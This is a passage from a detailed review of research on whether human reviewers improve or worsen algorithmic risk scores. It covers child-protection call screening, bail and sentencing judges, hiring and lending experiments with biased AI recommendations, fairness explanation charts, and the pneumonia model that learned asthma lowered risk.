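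A smaller gap could still harm children if the county stopped investigating families whose children were at risk. The share of reports that staff rejected and that were followed by a foster care placement within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the unwarranted disparity, meaning the gap between Black and White children at the same risk of later maltreatment, fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. They can only give a range because they don't know what would have happened to investigated children without an investigation.

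The gap in how often children were taken from their homes within three months also fell. Abuse reports serve as a control group because the county investigates all of them whatever the score. Relative to the change for abuse reports, the gap for neglect reports fell by 1.7 points from 3.5. This estimate assumes that the gap would have changed equally for both kinds of report without the tool. It is significant only at the 10% level, and a 95% confidence interval would just include zero. The officials who decide whether to remove a child never see the score, so any effect must come from which families the screeners send them.

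Other researchers found little or no change in the screening gap. Fogliato and colleagues report that the launch did not affect racial disparities, and the gap fell only from 7.8 points to 7.1 in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data. Neither study used data from before 2015. The study by Fogliato and colleagues also had less than a third as many reports and a strict threshold for significance, so it could easily have missed a change of 3 points. The evidence that the tool did not widen the gap is stronger than the evidence for how much the tool narrowed it.

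### Which comparison is fair

In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points for staff before the tool was introduced, 17.9 for the tool alone and 7.1 for staff using the tool. Staff therefore had a much smaller gap than the tool alone, and using the tool did not widen it. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed the staff's gap by 3.3 points, which is consistent with staff having a smaller gap than the tool alone.

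They object to the first comparison because it is purely theoretical. The county designed the tool to inform people's decisions, and nobody has used it to make decisions without them. They consider staff working without the tool the relevant alternative for policymakers, because that is the system the tool replaced.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the county's assurance that it never fully automates these decisions, but they cite critics who fear that a future government might do so to save money. They estimate what families would face if that happened. Even if full automation is unlikely, it is also the right comparison for measuring what the staff's discretion contributes.

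However, the calculation assumes a hypothetical policy. In the corrected data, a cutoff of 15 would mean investigating 59% of Black and white children, whereas staff investigated 47%. A county with a limited number of investigators would probably choose a higher cutoff, and the gap might then be smaller than 17.9 points. But even the mandatory cases alone had a gap of 12 points, so decisions made by the tool alone would probably still have been more unequal than the staff's.

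### A randomised trial of a similar tool

In another child protection agency, researchers randomized staff access to a similar score, so the comparison did not depend on assumptions about trends. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that access to the score reduced unwarranted racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the trial also found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries.

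This agency's tool gave staff information but did not make investigation the default, which may be why the effect appeared at low scores instead of high ones. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led staff to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. They describe the staff as keen to treat families more equally, and such staff may be unusually willing to revise their beliefs. Only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so it is uncertain whether the same would happen in a county like Allegheny.

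## Evidence from bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. If the judge sets money bail, a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. Many courts give judges a risk score and a recommendation. In one large city, about 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and the rest did better. In a Wisconsin county, however, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

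### Why nobody can simply count a judge's mistakes

Bail records have the same gap as records of refused loans. If a judge detains a man whom the score rated as low risk, nobody finds out whether he would have missed court or been arrested again. But if she releases someone whom the score rated as high risk, the records show whether that person missed court or was arrested again.

Looking only at released defendants with similar scores doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have detained the others for good reasons that are missing from the data. Assuming how the detained defendants would have behaved doesn't help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested the assumptions that none of them would have misbehaved and that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges did worse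 than the score.

Courts offer a way around this when they assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so that different judges get similar defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the fact that lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, and that the records show what those people did. The researchers could start with the defendants lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to detain as well, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. If fewer of the people who remained free got into trouble than of those the strict judge released, the algorithm had chosen better than the strict judge.

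*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that letting an algorithm decide could reduce the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. Their algorithm combined many decision trees, so it was opaque. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that most of the scores courts use are much simpler. The 42% figure also doesn't measure the effect of human review, since it comes from replacing judges rather than advising them.

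### Sixty-two judges and a points score

Angelova and colleagues measured what judges added to a score the judges already had. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The version they published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result as the 2023 working paper.

These judges could see almost everything about the model. It added up points for factors such as age, previous convictions, current charges and being on probation. The judges' report showed two scores, each from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and listed every factor that counted. The court had trained the judges in the points system, and they could work out the exact totals. The model recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, which was 16% of cases.

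The report also contained facts the model did not use, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number, details of the charge, and an officer's notes about mental illness or threats to a victim. Judges generally decided from this report before speaking to the defendant, who then appeared by video for less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

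A judge may override the score simply because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set its cutoff. To separate this from poor judgment, Angelova and colleagues calculated

judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate

where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. If she ranks defendants exactly as the score does, the difference is zero, however strict she is.

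The second term includes people who would have been released under the score but whom the judge detained. To estimate it, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for all defendants below a given score against the misconduct rate among those she released. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among those she released would be the rate for the whole group. The researchers therefore drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

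The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than following the score would have at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. These are estimates for the judges as a group, because the figures for individual judges are too noisy to show for certain which judges did well. But the differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half.

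The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the extended line gives 14.7% for all defendants. If both figures are right, only about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so judges would have detained people who were less risky on average than those they released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points, so the detained defendants could easily have been as risky as the released ones. The comparison with the score is more certain, because a method that relied less on extending the line still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the score.

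Angelova and colleagues also measured unwarranted disparity by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Only about a third of judges had a smaller disparity than the score would have produced. Judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to be fairer, although they did not eliminate the disparity.

All of this assumes that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges have other aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges who received risk scores at sentencing. These judges were lenient towards young defendants, even though youth raises the risk of reoffending, because courts traditionally consider young people less to blame. A researcher who counted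 only new offences would mistake this leniency for poor prediction.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues put judges in a weaker group if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the score. They put all other judges in a stronger group, which therefore includes some whose advantage is uncertain. On average, misconduct was 1.5 points lower in the stronger group than under the score, and 3.5 points higher in the weaker group.

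The two groups overrode the score about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. No other background characteristic, including experience, race, gender, political affiliation and having a law degree, predicted which group a judge was in.

Weaker and stronger judges used private information differently. Weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, which does predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more importance to race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

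Weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Some judges heard the case of a person arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants but did not change significantly for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall. This is one way discretion can add bias even if judges don't intend to treat anyone differently.

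Better prediction may not fully explain the stronger judges' results. They were 9 points more likely than weaker judges to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, the stronger judges may have made some defendants less risky instead of picking safer ones to release. A recommendation that only says whether to detain or release a defendant can't reduce risk in this way.

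### Kentucky's new recommendation

Reviewers can also change their decisions when the prediction stays the same. In Kentucky, a court officer called the judge, described the defendant and the alleged crime, and could say whether a checklist rated the risk as low, moderate or high. The judge did not hear the number of points behind the rating and decided within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The checklist did not change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

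Albright studied about 131,000 cases from just before and after the change. Release without money bail rose 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk cases than for high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. The rate had been 31% before, so this was an increase of about half.

Part of that increase may have come from the ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them and some had previously ignored them. Albright therefore looked at cases near the cutoff, where a score of 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high. Being on the moderate side raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 afterwards. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate of release without money bail among people who scored 14. After allowing for judges who had not been using the ratings, Albright estimates the effect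 of the recommendation itself at 30–40% in these marginal cases.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, who can say she did what the legislature advised if a released defendant commits a crime. This fits with the pretrial officer in Virginia who opposed release in rape cases because he feared blame. Kentucky's judges may also simply have thought they should follow the new law. In either case, a judge may accept a recommendation without becoming more convinced that the prediction behind it is right.

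The legislature's cutoff was also a policy choice. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cutoff that matched that practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. The study's abstract and introduction report no effect on the gap between Black and white defendants, so the study is better evidence about why judges accept recommendations than about whether judges apply them fairly.

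### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a score, so that they could compare the judge's decisions with and without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge could impose cash bail or release the person without a deposit.

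The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors covering age and criminal history. In some cases, the judge saw separate ratings of the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime, along with a recommendation based on a fixed rule that used those ratings. In the other cases, the same judge decided without the ratings or the recommendation.

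The trial still had no such outcomes for people who received cash bail. Randomisation helps because the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released should be the same with and without the score. Some of those people received bail unnecessarily. The rest went free and stayed out of trouble, and researchers can count them. If this group is 3 percentage points smaller when the judge sees the score, unnecessary bail must have risen by 3 points.

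The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases when she couldn't see it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change her accuracy, overall or for white or non-white people separately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude in their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

The score alone decided no cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. Even so, it would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. It would also have made more mistakes in total for non-white people, but the total for everyone together was too uncertain to tell whether the score or the judge made more. The judge was clearly better if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who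 is arrested again. The score was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them mainly to illustrate their method.

### Why the score looks better in one study than in the other

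The two studies used different cutoffs for the score. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation unchanged, and following it would have meant imposing bail more often than the judge did. The invented figures below, for 100 defendants of whom 20 would be arrested again if released, show how much the choice of cutoff can matter.

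| | Judge | Score at the judge's release rate | Score at its own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Detained unnecessarily | 14 | 12 | 28 |
| Released and arrested again | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Total mistakes | 28 | 24 | 36 |

The score is better than the judge at picking out risky people, but it makes more mistakes because its cutoff is too strict. Angelova and colleagues would compare the first two columns and conclude that the judge should follow the score, while Ben-Michael and colleagues would compare the first and third and conclude that she shouldn't. A court could benefit from the score's better ranking by choosing a more lenient cutoff, much as Kentucky's legislature did.

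Other differences may matter. The scores differed, and the mid-Atlantic city had developed and tested its own on local defendants. Its judges usually decided before the hearing, so they had little chance to learn anything beyond the written report. They also varied widely in skill, and a trial in one county could easily have involved a judge better than most of them.

### Whether a readable score helped

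Rudin expects judges who can see how a score works to combine it more sensibly with what else they know. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city are a good test of this because they had the list of factors and training in the points system, but most of them still did worse than the score.

The judges also seem to have counted a factor twice, a mistake that a readable score should help to prevent. Being on probation or parole already counted towards the score, yet among defendants with the same score, judges in both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole. Counting a factor twice can be reasonable if a simple score gives it too little weight. But when Angelova and colleagues predicted the judges' decisions from the score's inputs, the predicted decisions led to slightly more misconduct than following the score did, although the difference was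 uncertain.

The stronger judges differed from the others in how they used facts that weren't in the score. Both groups used the listed factors in nearly the same way, so the stronger judges' advantage did not come from a better reading of the formula. A judge can use a list of the score's inputs to see which facts the score leaves out, but not to determine which of those facts matter.

These studies don't show that hiding the formula would have been better, because none of them compared judges who could see it with judges who couldn't, as the apartment experiments did with laypeople. Judges with an opaque score might have done even worse. The readable score was also nearly as accurate as a more complex model. Angelova and colleagues built one from the same inputs, and it would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points. None of the studies measured whether judges noticed wrong entries,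 like the ones that Rudin and Carlson describe in COMPAS forms, though a visible list of inputs could be most useful for noticing them.

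## Experiments with biased recommendations and with explanations of bias

The judges and call screeners used existing scores, so we can't tell from their records what they would have done with a more biased score. In an experiment, researchers can choose how biased the recommendations are and which group they favour. Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany gave a discriminatory AI as much weight as a fair one, although the researchers had told them which one they were using. In an American experiment, people who screened résumés mostly picked candidates from the racial group that the AI favoured. It is much less clear whether reviewers make fairer corrections when someone shows them how biased the AI is.

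### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To measure how well the applicants would do a job, the researchers asked them to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To measure whether they would repay a loan, the researchers lent each of them 100 points, tripled the amount, and let them send back anything from 0 to 300. The average applicant completed 61 sums and sent back 108 points.

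*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, explains how the team built two kinds of AI from these results. The "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The team tried to correct this bias with specialised software but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. They made the "fair" AI by leaving out both.

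Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants had done well. A third of the professionals worked without an AI, a third with the fair one and a third with the generic one. Those with an AI saw a table of the traits it rated highly and the type of applicant it favored. For each pair, they also saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every trait, which the researchers derived with LIME. The generic AI might show two minus signs next to "Female" and two plus signs next to "Male".

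The researchers also told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI that relying on it would not. These reviewers therefore knew much more about their AI's bias than a loan officer normally would. They had no private information about the applicants, because the generic AI used every trait they could see.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also didn't rate the fair AI as fairer or more accurate than the generic one. Some may not have minded the discrimination. When asked whether it was acceptable in the experiment to choose an applicant by gender or nationality, they gave an average answer between "rarely" and "sometimes". In interviews afterwards,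 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

### How the two AIs changed the choices

The regression results imply that, without an AI, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. German professionals chose a German over an otherwise similar Italian about 56% of the time, and Italian professionals chose the two about equally often.

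With the fair AI, the preference for women was no longer detectable, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The Commission's short summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), says that the fair AI reduced gender bias. That bias was against men, but a reader could easily think the fair AI helped women.

The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. This included the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. Accounts of its effect on gender bias differ. According to the report's summary and the conference paper, it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The report's results section says it reduced discrimination against men overall, and describes a new bias against women only among male professionals. The second account is more cautious and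 fits better with the finding that the AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices.

Gillis and colleagues' model of a biased loan officer would predict that the fair AI would fail on nationality, because a recommendation that ignores nationality gives a German professional no reason to revise a mistaken belief about Italians. The model doesn't explain why the preference for women disappeared, but that preference was only 4 points above an even split, so chance may be part of the reason.

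Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. This is true compared with professionals working alone, since the AI introduced a bias against Italians that Italian professionals had not shown. But compared with letting the AI decide, the professionals made its bias much smaller. If people accept 55% of recommendations and reject 45% in both directions, the earlier formula for random overrides leaves a tenth of any gap between groups (1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10).

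They also threw away nearly all of the AI's accuracy. The table shows how well the applicants performed on average.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by borrowers the professionals chose | 109 | 110 | 107 |
| Points repaid by borrowers the AI recommended | | 120 | 115 |
| Sums completed by applicants the professionals chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums completed by applicants the AI recommended | | 65 | 61 |

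The professionals did no better than chance, with or without an AI. The AI's own advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same group of applicants. If the figures are roughly right, leaving out gender and nationality lowered the AI's results by 5 points per loan and about 4 sums per hire. A bank that used the fair AI would see this reduction only if its staff followed the recommendations, which the professionals in this experiment mostly did not do.

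### Whether people followed the AI selectively

The conference paper concludes that professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. This sounds like selective adherence, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied in public administration in 2023. Gaudeul and colleagues cite that study among research showing that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. They also cite an article by Selten and colleagues, which found that public employees who deal directly with citizens trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. That trust can be sensible if their judgment is good, and it becomes selective adherence only when the AI confirms a belief about a group.

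People can also appear to follow an AI selectively when it influences them equally in every case. Suppose a professional working alone would choose the German applicant over the Italian 56% of the time, and any recommendation raises her chance of choosing the recommended applicant by 3 percentage points. She then follows the AI 59% of the time when it recommends the German and 47% of the time when it recommends the Italian. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the preference she already had. To detect selective adherence, researchers need to know what people would have chosen without the recommendation, and whether advice that matches their preference moves them further than advice that goes against it.

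The Commission's experiment allows this comparison, and most of the evidence is against selective adherence. Before making any choices, the professionals stated which types of applicant they preferred and how much each trait mattered to them. These preferences predicted their choices about as strongly without an AI as with either AI. The exception is that the generic AI, which favoured men, shifted male professionals' choices more than female professionals' choices. The report contradicts itself on nationality. One passage describes a larger effect on Italian professionals, and another describes a larger effect on German ones.

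The same result bears on Khan's warning that a more precise model could help biased reviewers discriminate more effectively. The professionals' preferences had no more influence when they had an AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because Khan's argument depends on reviewers relying on the predictions, and these professionals hardly did.

An experiment with 242 managers gives clearer evidence that people use an algorithm less when they dislike its advice. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes this work by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys. The managers rated a hypothetical employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's rating. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee.

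Letting managers adjust the final rating did not make them more willing to use a low one. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised the share willing to do so from 42% to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood how it reached its rating. This gives some support for interpretable models, although the experiment measured whether managers used the rating, not whether it was right. It also measured leniency towards only one employee, so it doesn't show whether managers are more lenient towards some groups than others.

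### Résumés screened with a racially biased AI

People followed recommendations much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). The researchers recruited Americans online and asked them to pick three of five candidates to interview for a job. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. These four had résumés of similar quality, which other people had rated beforehand. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student or heritage associations signalled their race.

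Participants had four minutes to screen each set of five résumés. They screened the first set without AI recommendations and the next three with them. The researchers told them that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and saved time, and revealed its real purpose only afterwards. The researchers chose the recommended candidates themselves, without using an AI, and so controlled how strongly the recommendations favoured one race.

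In the moderate conditions, the researchers matched the strength of the bias to that of three real language models they had used to rank résumés for these jobs. The models favoured White candidates, and the researchers also tested the same bias in reverse. In the severe conditions, the recommendations included both candidates of one group and neither of the other. For some participants, the severe bias followed American stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and the others for low-status jobs, while for the rest it contradicted them.

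The analysis covers 528 participants and 1,526 screening decisions. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates, followed by how often participants picked both White candidates and only one of the others.

| The AI recommended | High-status jobs: AI / participants | Low-status jobs: AI / participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | – / 49% | – / 41% |
| Both groups equally | 50% / 49% | 50% / 54% |
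| White candidates more often | 74% / 75% | 77% / 70% |
| Only White candidates | 100% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Non-White candidates more often | 26% / 25% | 24% / 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% / 9% | 0% / 14% |

Participants' choices with an AI that treated both groups equally did not differ significantly from their choices with no AI. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its bias almost exactly. They resisted a little only when the bias was severe, and even then their choices moved most of the way towards it.

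The 90% figure in Wilson and colleagues' abstract is easy to misread. The researchers excluded any decision in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so every remaining selection included three of the four qualified ones. A selection that favoured White candidates therefore included both White candidates and one from the other group. If 90% of selections favoured White candidates, each White candidate had a 95% chance of being picked and each of the others had a 55% chance, a disparity of 40 percentage points. Someone who always took the two recommended candidates and added a third would have produced a disparity of 50 points. With the moderate bias, which is closer to what real models do, participants produced a disparity of about 25 points in high-status jobs.

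The design made the recommendations unusually influential because all four qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants could let the AI break the tie without accepting a weaker candidate. The experiment didn't test whether people would also follow a biased recommendation against a clearly stronger candidate. But choices between similar candidates are common in hiring, and a biased AI could do the most harm unnoticed in these cases because each decision looks reasonable by itself.

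This may also be why Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI so much more than the European professionals did. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had opinions about all of these. The Americans had four minutes to read five résumés, and saw only who was recommended. Most had little or no hiring experience. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

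Disliking the AI's advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Participants who said the recommendations were not important to them barely changed their choices when a severe bias followed stereotypes, but changed them by 49 points on average when it contradicted stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may more easily notice a bias they already know about. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis, so they are better treated as ideas to test in another experiment.

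### Taking an implicit association test first

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before they screened any résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, to see whether they pair high status more readily with White people than with people of another race. Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

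Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could lead people to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype 13% more often. The preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7% for high-status jobs, while the preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6% for low-status jobs.

These figures are less reliable than they seem. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but no comparison between specific pairs of conditions was significant. The effect also covers all the screening decisions together, including those made without an AI, so it isn't good evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI in particular, although Wilson and colleagues present it that way.

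Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices. If the test worked, it may have done so by making people think about race and status just before they read the résumés. In that case, a short reminder might have worked just as well, and it is unclear how long the effect of either would last for someone who screens résumés every day.

### Showing reviewers how biased the AI is

A more direct approach is to tell reviewers about the AI's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations when they noticed that these were biased. The European professionals, however, gave both AIs the same weight even though the researchers had told them about the bias. The form of the explanation may matter, since Wilson and colleagues also cite work by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl to support the claim that only some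 forms reduce overreliance.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart designed to show people an AI's racial bias as they make a decision. They recruited 48 Americans without relevant expertise, half Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. Each profile gave the person's name, age, sex, race, current charge and criminal record, along with a photograph from an unrelated collection.

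In the original data, race and sex are linked to criminal records and reoffending. The researchers removed this link by copying each record and assigning the copies to Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Reoffending was therefore equally common in all four groups, so no real difference in risk could justify a participant treating them differently.

The chart showed the overall size and direction of the AI's bias as a vertical line, and the contribution of each input as a bar. Daish and colleagues explain how someone could calculate such a chart for a real model. For the measure they used, the overall bias is

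S = (share of denials that were correct in the majority group) − (share that were correct in the minority group)

If 70% of the model's denials were correct for White candidates and 55% for Black candidates, S would be 15 points. To find the contribution of one input, such as the number of previous crimes, the analyst shuffles its values among the candidates, runs the model again and recalculates S. If S fell from 15 points to an average of 5 over many shuffles, that input's bar in the chart would be 10 points.

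The experiment had no model to explain. A random number generator produced the bias values in the charts, and the researchers paired high and low values equally often with recommendations to grant and to deny. The recommendations were right exactly half the time for every group. Participants could therefore learn nothing from the charts about a particular recommendation. At most, the charts could remind them that an AI may be biased, so the experiment tested a warning rather than an explanation.

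Participants made some decisions alone, some with recommendations, and some with recommendations and the chart. They were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Daish and colleagues measured unfairness as the gap between each participant's accuracy for men and for women, or for Black and White candidates, regardless of which group it favoured. These gaps were much smaller with the chart. The share of denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%.

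Participants rated the system easier to use when they worked alone (76 out of 100) than with the chart (65). They agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Why the gaps may have shrunk anyway

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. These numbers affect the measured gaps, because even an unbiased person tends to show larger gaps over fewer decisions. Someone who judges four men and four women might get three of the men right and two of the women. Her gap is 25 points, even if she was equally likely to be right about everyone. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, chance gaps in favour of men could not cancel out those in favour of women.

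The last row of the table shows the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, if each decision is independent of the others.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported accuracy gap between men and women | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Reported accuracy gap between Black and White candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
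| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

None of the reported gaps is larger than chance would produce. The apparent gain in fairness could therefore come entirely from the unequal numbers of decisions in the conditions, and participants may not have had much measurable bias to begin with. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged the effect of the unequal numbers to be non-significant. They also varied the order of the conditions between participants, but this doesn't correct for the unequal numbers, because each condition kept its own number of decisions wherever it came in the order.

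Gaps in how often participants denied parole fell similarly, from 27 points to 14 between Black and White candidates, and the same objection applies. The improvement in the accuracy of denials is doubtful for a related reason. Half of the candidates reoffended, and participants working alone were right 60% of the time, so at least 56% of all their denials must have been correct. The reported figure of 45% is lower because it averages each participant's percentage, and someone who denied parole only once or twice in eight decisions could easily score zero. Such scores become rare with 32 decisions.

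The experiment therefore leaves open whether showing reviewers an AI's bias makes their decisions fairer. A better test would use the same number of decisions in every condition and compare a chart of a real model's bias with a chart of random numbers. If both charts worked equally well, an organisation could use a simple warning instead of calculating the model's bias.

A bias of 15 points is measured across thousands of the model's decisions, so even an accurate chart doesn't show a reviewer which decisions are wrong. If she knows that the model is wrong more often when it denies parole to Black candidates, she has a reason to check those denials more carefully. But if the file contains nothing that the model missed, she can only guess which denials to reverse, and she will release some people whom the model had judged correctly.

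## Correcting the model instead of the single decision

A reviewer who knows that a model is biased, but not which of its decisions are wrong, can do little when reviewing a single case. Someone with access to the model can change what it has learned, which changes every later decision. The case for requiring an interpretable model is strongest here, because the person has to know which part of the model to change.

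### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, but a system that learned readable rules produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

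Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide who could stay at home would have withheld that care from them.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma, and they knew how to repair it. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair, such as a similar error about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but had a visible weight for asthma that anyone could change.

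Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method. Its graph for asthma showed the same lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, possibly for the same reason, and the original project had noticed neither. These two findings are better evidence that reading the model is useful than the asthma graph is, because the researchers already knew to look for the asthma effect.

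Each term in the model adds to a total score s, and the predicted risk of death is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

An average patient scores about −2.2, a predicted risk of 10%. If asthma contributed −0.5 (an invented figure), an otherwise average patient with asthma would score −2.7, a risk of 6%. Without changing the other terms, an expert can set the asthma term to zero, which raises that patient's predicted risk to 10%, or to +0.5, which raises it to 15%. The records are little help in choosing between zero and +0.5, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

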